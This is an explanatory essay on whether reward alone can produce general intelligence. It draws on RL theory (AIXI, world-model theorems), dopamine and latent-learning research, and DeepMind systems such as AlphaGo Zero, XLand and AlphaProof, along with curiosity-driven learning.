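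In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that intelligence can serve reward but deny that a single-number reward is enough. They were replying to Silver and colleagues, who had written that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues want to give the agent a vector, a list of separate rewards for objectives such as speed and safety.

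Their mathematical objection is that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose a self-driving taxi has three policies: one that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, one that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a compromise that scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of the extreme policies has a weighted sum of 5 or more, while the compromise has 4. So no choice of weights makes the compromise the top-scoring policy, although a passenger who cared most about the weaker of the two scores would want it.

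This problem comes more from weighted sums than from single numbers. The designer could reward the taxi with the lower of its two scores at the end of each trip, which is a single reward and selects the compromise. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument about lexicographic goals, where any gain in safety outweighs every possible gain in speed. These goals violate continuity, so no single reward can express them. But probably few people have such goals, since a taxi that would not accept even a tiny increase in risk to save any amount of time would probably never drive.

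Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals seems more important in practice. An agent that receives separate rewards for speed and safety can learn about each, which it couldn't do from their sum alone, and can adapt almost immediately when the passenger's priorities change. They also expect designers to find separate rewards easier to specify, and users to get better explanations of the agent's trade-offs.

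They agree with Silver and colleagues that a single reward could produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language, although not the full complexity of human language. They also accept that an agent with a single external reward might develop several internal ones, but argue that building these in is more practical. This may well be good engineering advice, but it doesn't refute a hypothesis about what a single reward could produce in principle. The argument also does little to settle whether reward matters more than prediction, since a vector of rewards is still reward.

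### Universal intelligence and AIXI

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) made reward part of the definition of intelligence. It condensed psychologists' definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To measure this ability, a tester must tell the agent its goal. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to one goal, and explaining the goal in words would require it to understand language. Legg and Hutter therefore chose a reward signal. The agent always tries to maximise reward, but reward can come from winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another.

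Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all environments μ whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

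IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence by this measure, because it does well in one complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The simple program scores higher because it can exploit basic regularities in many environments. They are less sure how humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score, and suggest that some learning algorithms might score almost as high.

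The weights express a preference for simple hypotheses, or Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. An agent that is good in simple environments and poor in complex ones could fall behind other agents if the weights changed. K also depends somewhat on the programming language. Legg and Hutter say that changing the language changes K by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable languages, but a constant of 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

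The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It combines sequential decision theory, which covers how an agent should act when it knows its environment's probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's older theory of induction, which covers how a passive observer should predict when those probabilities are unknown. As Hutter explains in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, neither theory covers an agent that has to act in an unknown environment.

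AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). As observations and rewards come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. It then considers all possible continuations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Even this ideal agent needs both prediction and reward, because it uses prediction to work out what each action would lead to and reward to choose between those outcomes.

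AIXI does not show that reward is what makes an agent intelligent. Legg and Hutter included reward in their definition of intelligence because they needed a flexible way to communicate goals, and their measure does not depend on how the agent was built. A system that had learned only by prediction could score well if it treated the reward during the test as information about what to do. AIXI also can't be built, because no program can compute K. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

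### Why agents with many goals need a world model

Hutter built a predictor into AIXI. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that an agent cannot become general without a predictor, at least under certain assumptions.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and that its probabilities don't change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and have at least two actions. It receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal's depth is its number of successive subgoals. The theorem applies to any agent whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal up to depth n. The environment has no reward, and the theorem applies regardless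 of how the agent learned.

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely it is that pressing a button opens a door, and the true probability is 0.3. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals for the next 100 presses, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 50. A perfect agent switches when r reaches about 30, so the switching point reveals the probability. By repeating this for every action in every state, the observer can recover a complete world model from the agent's choices alone.

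Imperfect agents switch less precisely, but the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5, a perfect agent reveals it to within 0.1 at depth 51 and to within 0.01 at depth 5,001. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent reveals it to within 0.1 at depth 101. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore encode an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, although it may still know little about very rare events.

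The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. An agent that wants the door to open on the next press only has to know which button is most likely to open it, and its choices need not reveal how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough model from such an agent's choices.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank with depth at the rate the theorem would suggest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observable environments and less general agents.

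The theorem makes it harder to treat reward and prediction as alternatives. If RL produced an agent that succeeded at many deep goals, the agent's policy would contain the information a good predictor needs, even if nobody had trained it to predict. Richens and colleagues conclude that this removes a key motivation for approaches without an explicit model. That seems too strong, because the theorem also implies that if such an approach succeeded, it would produce an implicit model. The case for building an explicit model would then have to rest on other advantages, such as learning from less data.

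The theorem supports the reward-is-enough hypothesis less than it may seem to, because its agent succeeds at many goals it is given, whereas an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles has only one. Silver and colleagues would say that collecting pebbles in a rich environment involves many subgoals, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Richens and colleagues also say that a model encoded in the policy need not be one the agent uses for planning. An outsider can compute the probabilities from the agent's choices, which is compatible with many different mechanisms inside the agent.

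### Optimal agents and real learners

None of these theorems guarantees that a practical learner will reach the optimum. AIXI needs unlimited computation, and Richens and colleagues start with an agent that already succeeds. Abel, Dabney and colleagues explicitly leave out the effect of reward on learning, which can be very large. Suppose one maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit, while another also gives a small reward for each step towards the exit and subtracts the same amount for each step away. The shortest route is optimal in both, but a beginner gets useful feedback much sooner in the second. Sutton and Andrew Barto write in their RL textbook, in a passage that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote, that an agent that tries to maximise its reward may never reach the maximum.

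The theorems also cannot show that an agent acquired an ability through reward. If every action earns 0, every policy is optimal, including one that acts at random. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about classical theorems that describe rational agents as maximising utility, since even random behaviour may fit some utility and set of beliefs. A chess program that copied grandmasters could play the same moves as one that learned from wins and losses, and the same reward would describe both. Only evidence about how each program learned could show whether reward produced the ability.

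## Evidence from animals and brains

Animals offer some evidence on the role of reward in learning, because an experimenter can decide when an animal gets a reward and then observe what it learns. Those who see reward as central usually cite the brain cells that release dopamine, while sceptics cite rats that learned their way through a maze before they had ever found food in it.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

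Researchers had connected dopamine with reward well before they knew what dopamine neurons signal. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects. Rats press a bar to stimulate their dopamine pathways electrically, and often prefer this to food and sex. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys and argued that the neurons signal errors in the animal's prediction of reward.

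Their formula for the error comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton and Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate V of the return it can still expect, and compares it with what it finds out one step later:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward received and γ is the discount factor. The learner raises its earlier estimate if the error δ is positive, which means things are going better than expected, and lowers it if δ is negative.

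Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later. Let γ be 1, so the delay doesn't reduce the juice's value. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its prediction just before the light is always 0. Each table cell gives the reward plus the new prediction minus the old one.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
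| Before learning | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, juice omitted | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

As the monkey learns, it moves gradually from the first row to the second. If each error moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the right value, the prediction reaches about 0.89 after ten trials.

The neurons behaved much like the table. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever when a small light appeared. At first, most of its dopamine neurons fired a burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment when the juice would have come, even though that was more than a second after the light and nothing in between marked the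 time. Juice that came half a second early or late produced a burst again.

The formula also explains an older finding called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound the experimenter later adds to the light. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

This is impressive support for the idea that brains learn from reward, because the formula correctly predicts the timing of the bursts and dips as well as their direction. The match with behaviour is less surprising than the match with the neurons, since data on how animals learn inspired the method.

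Prediction errors also make it easier to learn when rewards are rare. A rat that takes a wrong turn may not reach the dead end until many steps later, but its prediction of reward can drop as soon as it enters a corridor that it associates with failure. Silver and colleagues use this idea to address whether a reward signal contains too little information. They answer that learned predictions of reward act as secondary signals that can drive further learning.

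Schultz and colleagues doubt that a single number is enough in realistic situations. The neurons responded in the same way to apple and to juice, and an animal that could not tell what had caused the error might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They therefore expect other parts of the brain to analyse what the reward was and which stimuli led to it. Their model also predicts only reward, so an animal that had V alone would know how good its prospects were but not what it was about to see.

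### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Jeong and colleagues challenged this reading of dopamine in 2022 with a model called ANCCR, in which the animal looks backwards from a reward to find its cause. Suppose a bell rings 90 times an hour, and food follows 9 of those rings and comes once without a bell. An animal looking forwards from the bell would expect food only 10% of the time, while one looking backwards from the food would find that a bell came first 90% of the time. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine in ANCCR conveys a causal association instead of a prediction error, and the memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the usual interval between rewards.

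The best evidence for this model may be the finding in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. The learning rate was proportional to the interval, so if rewards came every ten minutes instead of every minute, a mouse would learn ten times as much from each one and the same amount per hour. Standard prediction-error models update after each trial, so more cue-reward pairings in the same hour should produce more learning. These models could fit the result if their learning rate grew with the interval, but the error formula doesn't explain why it would.

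Qian and colleagues replied with an experiment designed to separate the two accounts. They weakened an association between a cue and a reward by giving extra rewards. The extra rewards weakened it more when they came without warning than when they followed another cue. A forward-looking account explains this easily, because an animal that expects unannounced rewards at any time gains less information from the original cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which defends ANCCR, calls it premature to conclude that the result favors the forward-looking account. Animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly equivalent, so if some cue still comes before every reward, the general association between cues and rewards survives and protects the original one. This explanation is reasonable, but it shows only that the experiment was not decisive.

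In both accounts, dopamine helps an animal learn what leads to rewards, so the dispute has less bearing on the role of reward than on how the brain learns. If ANCCR is right, the brain's method is less like the algorithms RL engineers use, and the dopamine recordings give those algorithms less support.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment on hungry rats in a maze with fourteen T-shaped units. Each rat ran the maze once a day, and the experimenters counted how often it entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, and a second group never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day onward.

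Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on their data, plots the rats' errors over 17 days. The regularly fed rats made steadily fewer errors. The rats that never found food improved only slightly. The third group performed like these rats until day 11, improved dramatically on day 12, and from then on did at least as well as the regularly fed rats.

Rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so day 12 was the first run that the food could have affected. A learner that used only the one-step error above would improve much more slowly. The first reward would change its estimate at the last junction, the second would change its estimate at the junction before that, and the estimate at the first junction would not change until the fourteenth rewarded run. Faster versions assign credit to the whole path at once, but they also assign some to the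 blind alleys along the way.

Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to use what they knew. His colleague Blodgett had found the same effect in a smaller maze, where errors dropped soon after the rats first found food, whether that was on the third day or the seventh. Food strongly affected whether the rats took the short route, but they seem to have learned much of the layout without it.

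It is harder to say whether the rats learned without any reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the common claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning doesn't require reinforcement. He also objected to the claims that behavioural theories could not explain the results and that Skinner thought reinforcement was necessary for learning. Release from the maze may have been a hidden reward, since the experimenters took each rat out when it reached the end. This might explain why even the unfed rats improved a little.

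An experiment by Spence and Lippitt largely gets around this problem. They trained rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty in a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats ran to each side twice a day for seven days, and after every run they went back to a cage with other rats, which was presumably a mild reward. Then the experimenters made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, most of the hungry rats went left and most of the thirsty rats went right. The mild reward had been the same for both sides, so it could not have taught them which side had the food.

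Curiosity may be rewarding, as a defender of reward could argue, and this may be why the rats explored. But it wouldn't explain what they learned while exploring, such as where the water was, because the reward would only measure how interesting a place is.

Tolman thought that the rats formed a "cognitive map", but a simpler structure, the successor representation, could also explain latent learning. For each place, it stores how often the animal expects to visit each other place, with later visits discounted. The value of a place is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward at the place it refers to. With a discount factor of 0.9, an animal three steps from the goal box stores 0.81 for the box if it expects to go straight there. This adds nothing to the value of the animal's position while the box is empty. When the animal finds food worth 1 in the box, the value rises from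 0 to 0.81 without the animal having to relearn the route.

An animal can learn these numbers from prediction errors about places, without any reward. The numbers depend on the routes the animal has taken, so how it explores before the food appears should make a difference. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* cites an experiment by Karn and Munn in which it did.

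The evidence for a full map is weaker. In Tolman's sunburst experiment, rats learned a winding route to food, and the experimenters then blocked it to see whether the rats would choose a new path straight to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take shortcuts. In the original experiment, the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat that headed for the light would have looked like one with a map.

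### Active inference and prior preferences

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues go further and try to derive action from prediction. In their theory, active inference, an observation o is surprising if the agent's model gives it a low probability P(o), and the amount of surprise is −log P(o). An agent can reduce surprise by changing its model to fit the world, or by acting so that the world fits the model. For example, a person whose model predicts a body temperature of about 37°C will put on a coat when their temperature starts to fall. Computing surprise exactly is usually too hard, so the agent minimises an upper bound on it, called free energy.

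This seems to imply that an animal should sit in a dark, silent room where nothing surprising happens. Friston's answer is that animals have built-in expectations, such as being fed, that a dark room would violate. The theory calls these expectations prior preferences. When the agent chooses a plan, it minimises the expected free energy, which in a common form is

−E[log P(o)] − expected information gain,

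where P(o) is now the preferred probability of an observation.

Minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected reward. If the preferred probabilities are 0.8 for food and 0.2 for no food, the reward is log 0.8 for food and log 0.2 for no food. Conversely, making P(o) proportional to exp(r(o)) turns a reward r(o) over a finite list of possible observations into preferences.

The second term makes the agent seek information. In the example, getting food instead of no food is worth log 4, and finding the answer to a question with two equally likely answers is worth log 2, so the agent values the answer half as much as the food. An RL engineer could add a similar curiosity bonus as an intrinsic reward, but would have to choose its weight. Active inference derives the weight from the same principle as the rest of the behaviour, but someone still has to say what the agent should want.

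Silver and colleagues reply that minimising surprise might produce several natural abilities, but does not provide a general intelligence that one can direct towards many different goals. For example, they think it could miss the social skills needed to find a mate or the tactics needed to checkmate an opponent. This is a good objection to minimising surprise without preferences. It does not apply to an agent with a strong prior preference for checkmate, although that preference then acts as a reward. Silver and colleagues seem aware that the two approaches are close, since they cite a paper Friston co-wrote among work that recasts reward maximisation in terms of probabilities.

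Active inference doesn't show that a system can act intelligently without anything like a reward. An engineer would normally still have to write the system's preferences or choose how it learns them.

### Evolution as the source of reward

No person chose what animals find rewarding. Silver and colleagues describe natural intelligence as the product of two processes. Natural selection for reproductive success may explain the brain a baby is born with. The baby then learns by trial and error to maximise an internal reward, which may explain the adult brain. Researchers have imitated this by evolving rewards in computer experiments.

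Selection also supplies innate knowledge, but only a limited amount. A human baby born in the Arctic would need to know about ice and polar bears, while one born in Africa would need to know about savannah and lions. Silver and colleagues argue that a brain cannot hold the knowledge for every life an animal might lead, so learning matters more as environments get richer and lives get longer.

Reproductive success is a reward only in a loose sense. Some variants in a population leave more offspring than others, but no animal receives its reproductive success as a number and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The rewards that animals do receive can work against reproductive success, as when rats choose electrical brain stimulation over food and sex.

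Evolution is still the clearest proof that general intelligence can arise without a human-designed reward. It is much weaker evidence of which ingredient was responsible, because it produced the brain's structure, learning rules and rewards together. No one has tested what an otherwise normal child would learn without internal rewards. Reward also poorly distinguishes general animals from narrow ones. Schultz and colleagues report that a simple rule based on the same prediction error accounts for how bees choose among flowers. If bees and people both learn from such errors, something else must explain why people can do so much more.

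Even a complete theory of the brain would not tell engineers how they must build general AI. Silver and colleagues themselves expect that artificial systems could have goals other than reproductive success, use methods other than mutation, and develop very different forms of intelligence. Machines can also learn from sources that animals don't have. Tolman's rats had to walk through the maze to learn its layout, whereas a program can be given the floor plan.

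## Learning from a score in games and formal mathematics

Board games are good for testing whether a system needs human examples, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and trained without any human games. When they announced it, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input".

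### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes in the current position and the seven before it. It produces a probability p for each of the 362 possible moves, and a value v that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its weights start out random.

The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, where the network supplies p and v. On the way, the search always takes the move with the highest value of

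Q + cP√(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions searched so far beyond that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. One move has Q = 0.10, P = 0.6 and 80 visits, so it scores about 0.17. Another has Q = 0.05, P = 0.1 and 4 visits, so it scores 0.25, and the search tries it next even though its Q is lower.

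When the search ends, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. These visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities, so they become the targets for training. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search divided its visits 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, the gradient on the logits is

(0.25 − 0.6, 0.65 − 0.3, 0.10 − 0.1) = (−0.35, 0.35, 0).

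This is the supervised rule of target minus current probability, but the targets come from the search instead of a human teacher. Training also moves v towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then makes the next searches stronger, which produces better targets.

The reward therefore affects the move probabilities, p, only indirectly. It trains v and scores any simulation that reaches the end of a game, v guides the search, and the search sets the targets for p. This avoids much of the slowness of learning from reward, because each search gives the network a full set of target probabilities, while a whole game gives it one result. AlphaGo Zero also doesn't fit a sharp contrast between reward and prediction, because the network learns only to predict the search's choices and the winner, but these predictions would have no connection to good play without the reward.

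### Self-play compared with human examples

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The older program had learned from human games, but it also had a different network and a different search, so the result doesn't show whether the human games mattered. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves in human games from the KGS Go server.

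The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the network trained by self-play. But the self-play program played better and defeated the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but their appendix lists a larger error for it (0.207) than for the self-play network (0.177).

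The finding shows that predicting expert moves and playing well are different skills. It doesn't show that training by prediction is inferior, because both networks learned to predict moves. One learned from a fixed collection of games, described in the appendix as amateur, and the other learned from a teacher that improved along with it. I expect a network trained to copy a much stronger player would do much better, but the experiment did not include one.

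A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but it started from human games and also used handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero therefore overcame any advantage Master gained from human examples. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences of human play and eventually played some new ones more often. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, surprisingly late in training.

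Silver and colleagues also tested how much the rest of the design contributed. They trained four kinds of network on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Using a residual network, which has extra connections that skip layers, added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and combining p and v in one network added about another 600. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. The search contributed even more, since the final program was rated 5,185 with it, while the network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion.

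### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still used some techniques specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the meaning of a Go position, so the developers created eight versions of each training position. They also tuned the search for Go and let a new network generate games only if it beat the current best by a sufficient margin. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which omitted all three. AlphaZero used nearly identical settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except that the random noise used to encourage exploration was scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

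AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and lost none of the 100 games in their match. The four-hour figure is a little misleading because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games, work that would take one chip more than two years. But AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, which also relied on features crafted by experts.

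The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. That description fits the learning algorithm but not any one trained copy. No experiment in the AlphaZero paper tests whether learning chess helps with shogi.

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out where each imagined move would lead. MuZero, DeepMind's next program in this line, instead plans with a world model that it has learned. Its developers applied it to Atari video games as well as to the three board games. They no longer had to give the planning algorithm the rules, but they still needed working games that enforced the rules and reported the score.

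### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Even within Go, skill learned by self-play can have surprising gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, describes opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo, a strong open-source program that learns by self-play. The main attacker leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then captures the ring before KataGo recognises the danger. The attack can work even when KataGo makes ten million search visits per move, over 6,000 times as many simulations as AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

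The reward was probably not the problem, since losing the ring can cost KataGo the game and the score reflects this. More likely, such rings seldom came up when KataGo played against itself. Its developer added positions from the attacks to the training data, which should have helped if a lack of examples was the only problem.

Defensive training helped KataGo but did not stop the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attackers that researchers made by training an earlier one further against the defended program. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version, which had received more defensive training, at 65,536 visits per move. Both rates were lower than the original attack achieved against an undefended KataGo.

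The new attacks put different shapes inside the ring. These shapes make little difference to the best play, and people handle them easily. This suggests that KataGo had learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general principle. An exact reward and millions of games can therefore produce a player that beats every human in ordinary play but still lacks a concept that a competent amateur would have. The attacks don't show whether the weakness comes from the training games, the network or both.

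### Breadth from many generated tasks

If practice at one game produces narrow skill, one remedy is to train on many games. DeepMind tried this in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A program generates both the landscapes and the multiplayer games played in them, so the agents can face a vast number of tasks. They learn by RL, without human demonstrations. The researchers trained them in generations, and each new generation started by learning from the best agent of the previous one.

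The researchers measured breadth using percentiles of the agents' normalised scores across an evaluation set. An agent with perfect scores on half the tasks and zero on the rest would average 50%, but its tenth percentile would be zero, so it is hard for an agent to look general by doing extremely well at a few things. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks held out from training, and the researchers say those tasks were impossible for humans too.

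This is better evidence of general ability than AlphaZero, because one agent had to play games it had not trained on. It also fits the prediction that richer environments produce broader abilities. But the held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks and shared their simulated physics and kinds of goal. Success on them therefore shows breadth within XLand, and the paper claims only that the results "hint at" a way of training agents with general capabilities across vast task spaces. XLand did not require agents to discuss a text or prove a theorem, and they could do neither.

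### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics is a much richer subject than games, but it still has an exact test of success. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and then a proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. Silver and Sutton present DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early sign of what they call the era of experience. By their account, it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by humans and then generated a hundred million more.

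*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account, with different counts. The network first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps, called tactics, from Lean's mathematical library. It began to learn from its own proofs only after this, using a tree search adapted from AlphaZero.

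Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. The team collected about a million in ordinary language, and a specially trained version of Google's Gemini language model turned them into about 80 million formal statements. Experts had first formalised about 2,500 problems by hand to train the model. Many of its translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

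The program attempted to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned only from the successful attempts. To avoid wasting effort on problems that were far too hard or too easy, the training system gave most weight to new problems and those with mixed results. It also increased the search effort after failures. Hubert and colleagues continued to use human proofs throughout training, drawing 10% of each batch from them.

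Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but people designed the reward. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, to encourage short proofs. If a tactic splits a theorem into two parts that need 3 and 5 further tactics, the return is −6, because the designers count only the longer branch. Adding both branches would give −9. Lean would accept the proof under either rule, but the designers preferred theirs because it encourages the program to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

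At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two or three days to solve each problem, far longer than contestants get. During that time it trained on variants of the problem, which Gemini generated using 791 example pairs.

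Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also managed the three that AlphaProof went on to solve, so the hand translation was less of an advantage than it may seem. Four of the five problems also required finding an answer before proving it correct. Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each, and AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

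Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. On past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof eventually solved about 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, succeeding on a third of the problems in one test, compared with 81% in algebra. Poorer practice problems may therefore explain part of the gap, although combinatorics may also be harder for this method.

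AlphaProof improved steadily on unseen problems during RL, so reward added something to what it had learned from human material. Hubert and colleagues report no version that started from random tactics, so we don't know how far it could have got without that material. They call the initial training on text an essential foundation.

### What people supplied to each system

The table applies the five kinds of human input to these systems. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ too little to need separate columns.

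| Human input | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | XLand agents | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | None | No demonstrations | Code, mathematical text and human proofs |
| Tasks or environment | The rules of each game | The simulator and the generator of worlds and games | Lean, its library and about a million problems |
| Reward rule | The game's result | Success in the generated games | A cost of 1 per tactic until Lean accepts the proof |
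| Learning algorithm | Network, tree search and training method | RL in successive generations | Language-model network, tree search and problem-selection rules |
| Selection criterion | Wins against the current best network (AlphaGo Zero only) | Score percentiles on an evaluation set | Expert comparisons of translators, and benchmark problems |

The main achievement of the game-playing systems, shown in the first row, is that a program can reach superhuman play without human examples when it has a simulator and an exact score. AlphaProof extends the method to formal mathematics, a harder subject, but it uses human examples.

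All of the systems used a designed reward. Even in Go, people had to choose how to score a game, because under the usual human rules the score is not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders. AlphaGo Zero's developers therefore trained it with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can always apply, and used Chinese rules for its matches.

In mathematics, a score for correctness also doesn't determine which problems are worth working on. Lean accepts a correct proof whether the statement is trivial or important. AlphaProof could work on worthwhile problems largely because people had already written a million of them. Hubert and colleagues say that moving from competitions to research would require building new theories, and they regard a sense of what is interesting or beautiful as an open question.

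## Experiments that replace the hand-written reward

An engineer can write a formula that roughly measures what is interesting, for example by rewarding an agent whenever it fails to predict what happens next. This reward doesn't depend on the task, so nobody has to write a new one for each game or robot. In other experiments, a program searches for the reward, or for the rule by which the agent learns from it. It is unclear how much human design these methods remove.

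### Curiosity as a reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 54 games and simulated tasks without using any score. One network, φ, turns each screen into a list of features. Another, f, predicts the features of the next screen from the current screen x and the agent's action a. The reward is the squared error of that prediction,

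r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where x′ is the screen that actually follows. Because f keeps learning, a familiar part of the game gradually stops being rewarding and the agent has to look elsewhere.

Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal much about the score. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, an agent can score highly if its only reward is +1 for every step it stays alive. Without the signal, death only returns the agent to the start of the game. The curious agents still learned to avoid dying, since they could already predict the start well.

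On 48 Atari games, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the games when φ learned its features, and in 70% when φ was an untrained random network. In some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score. Random play is a weak baseline, though, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent scored below it. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

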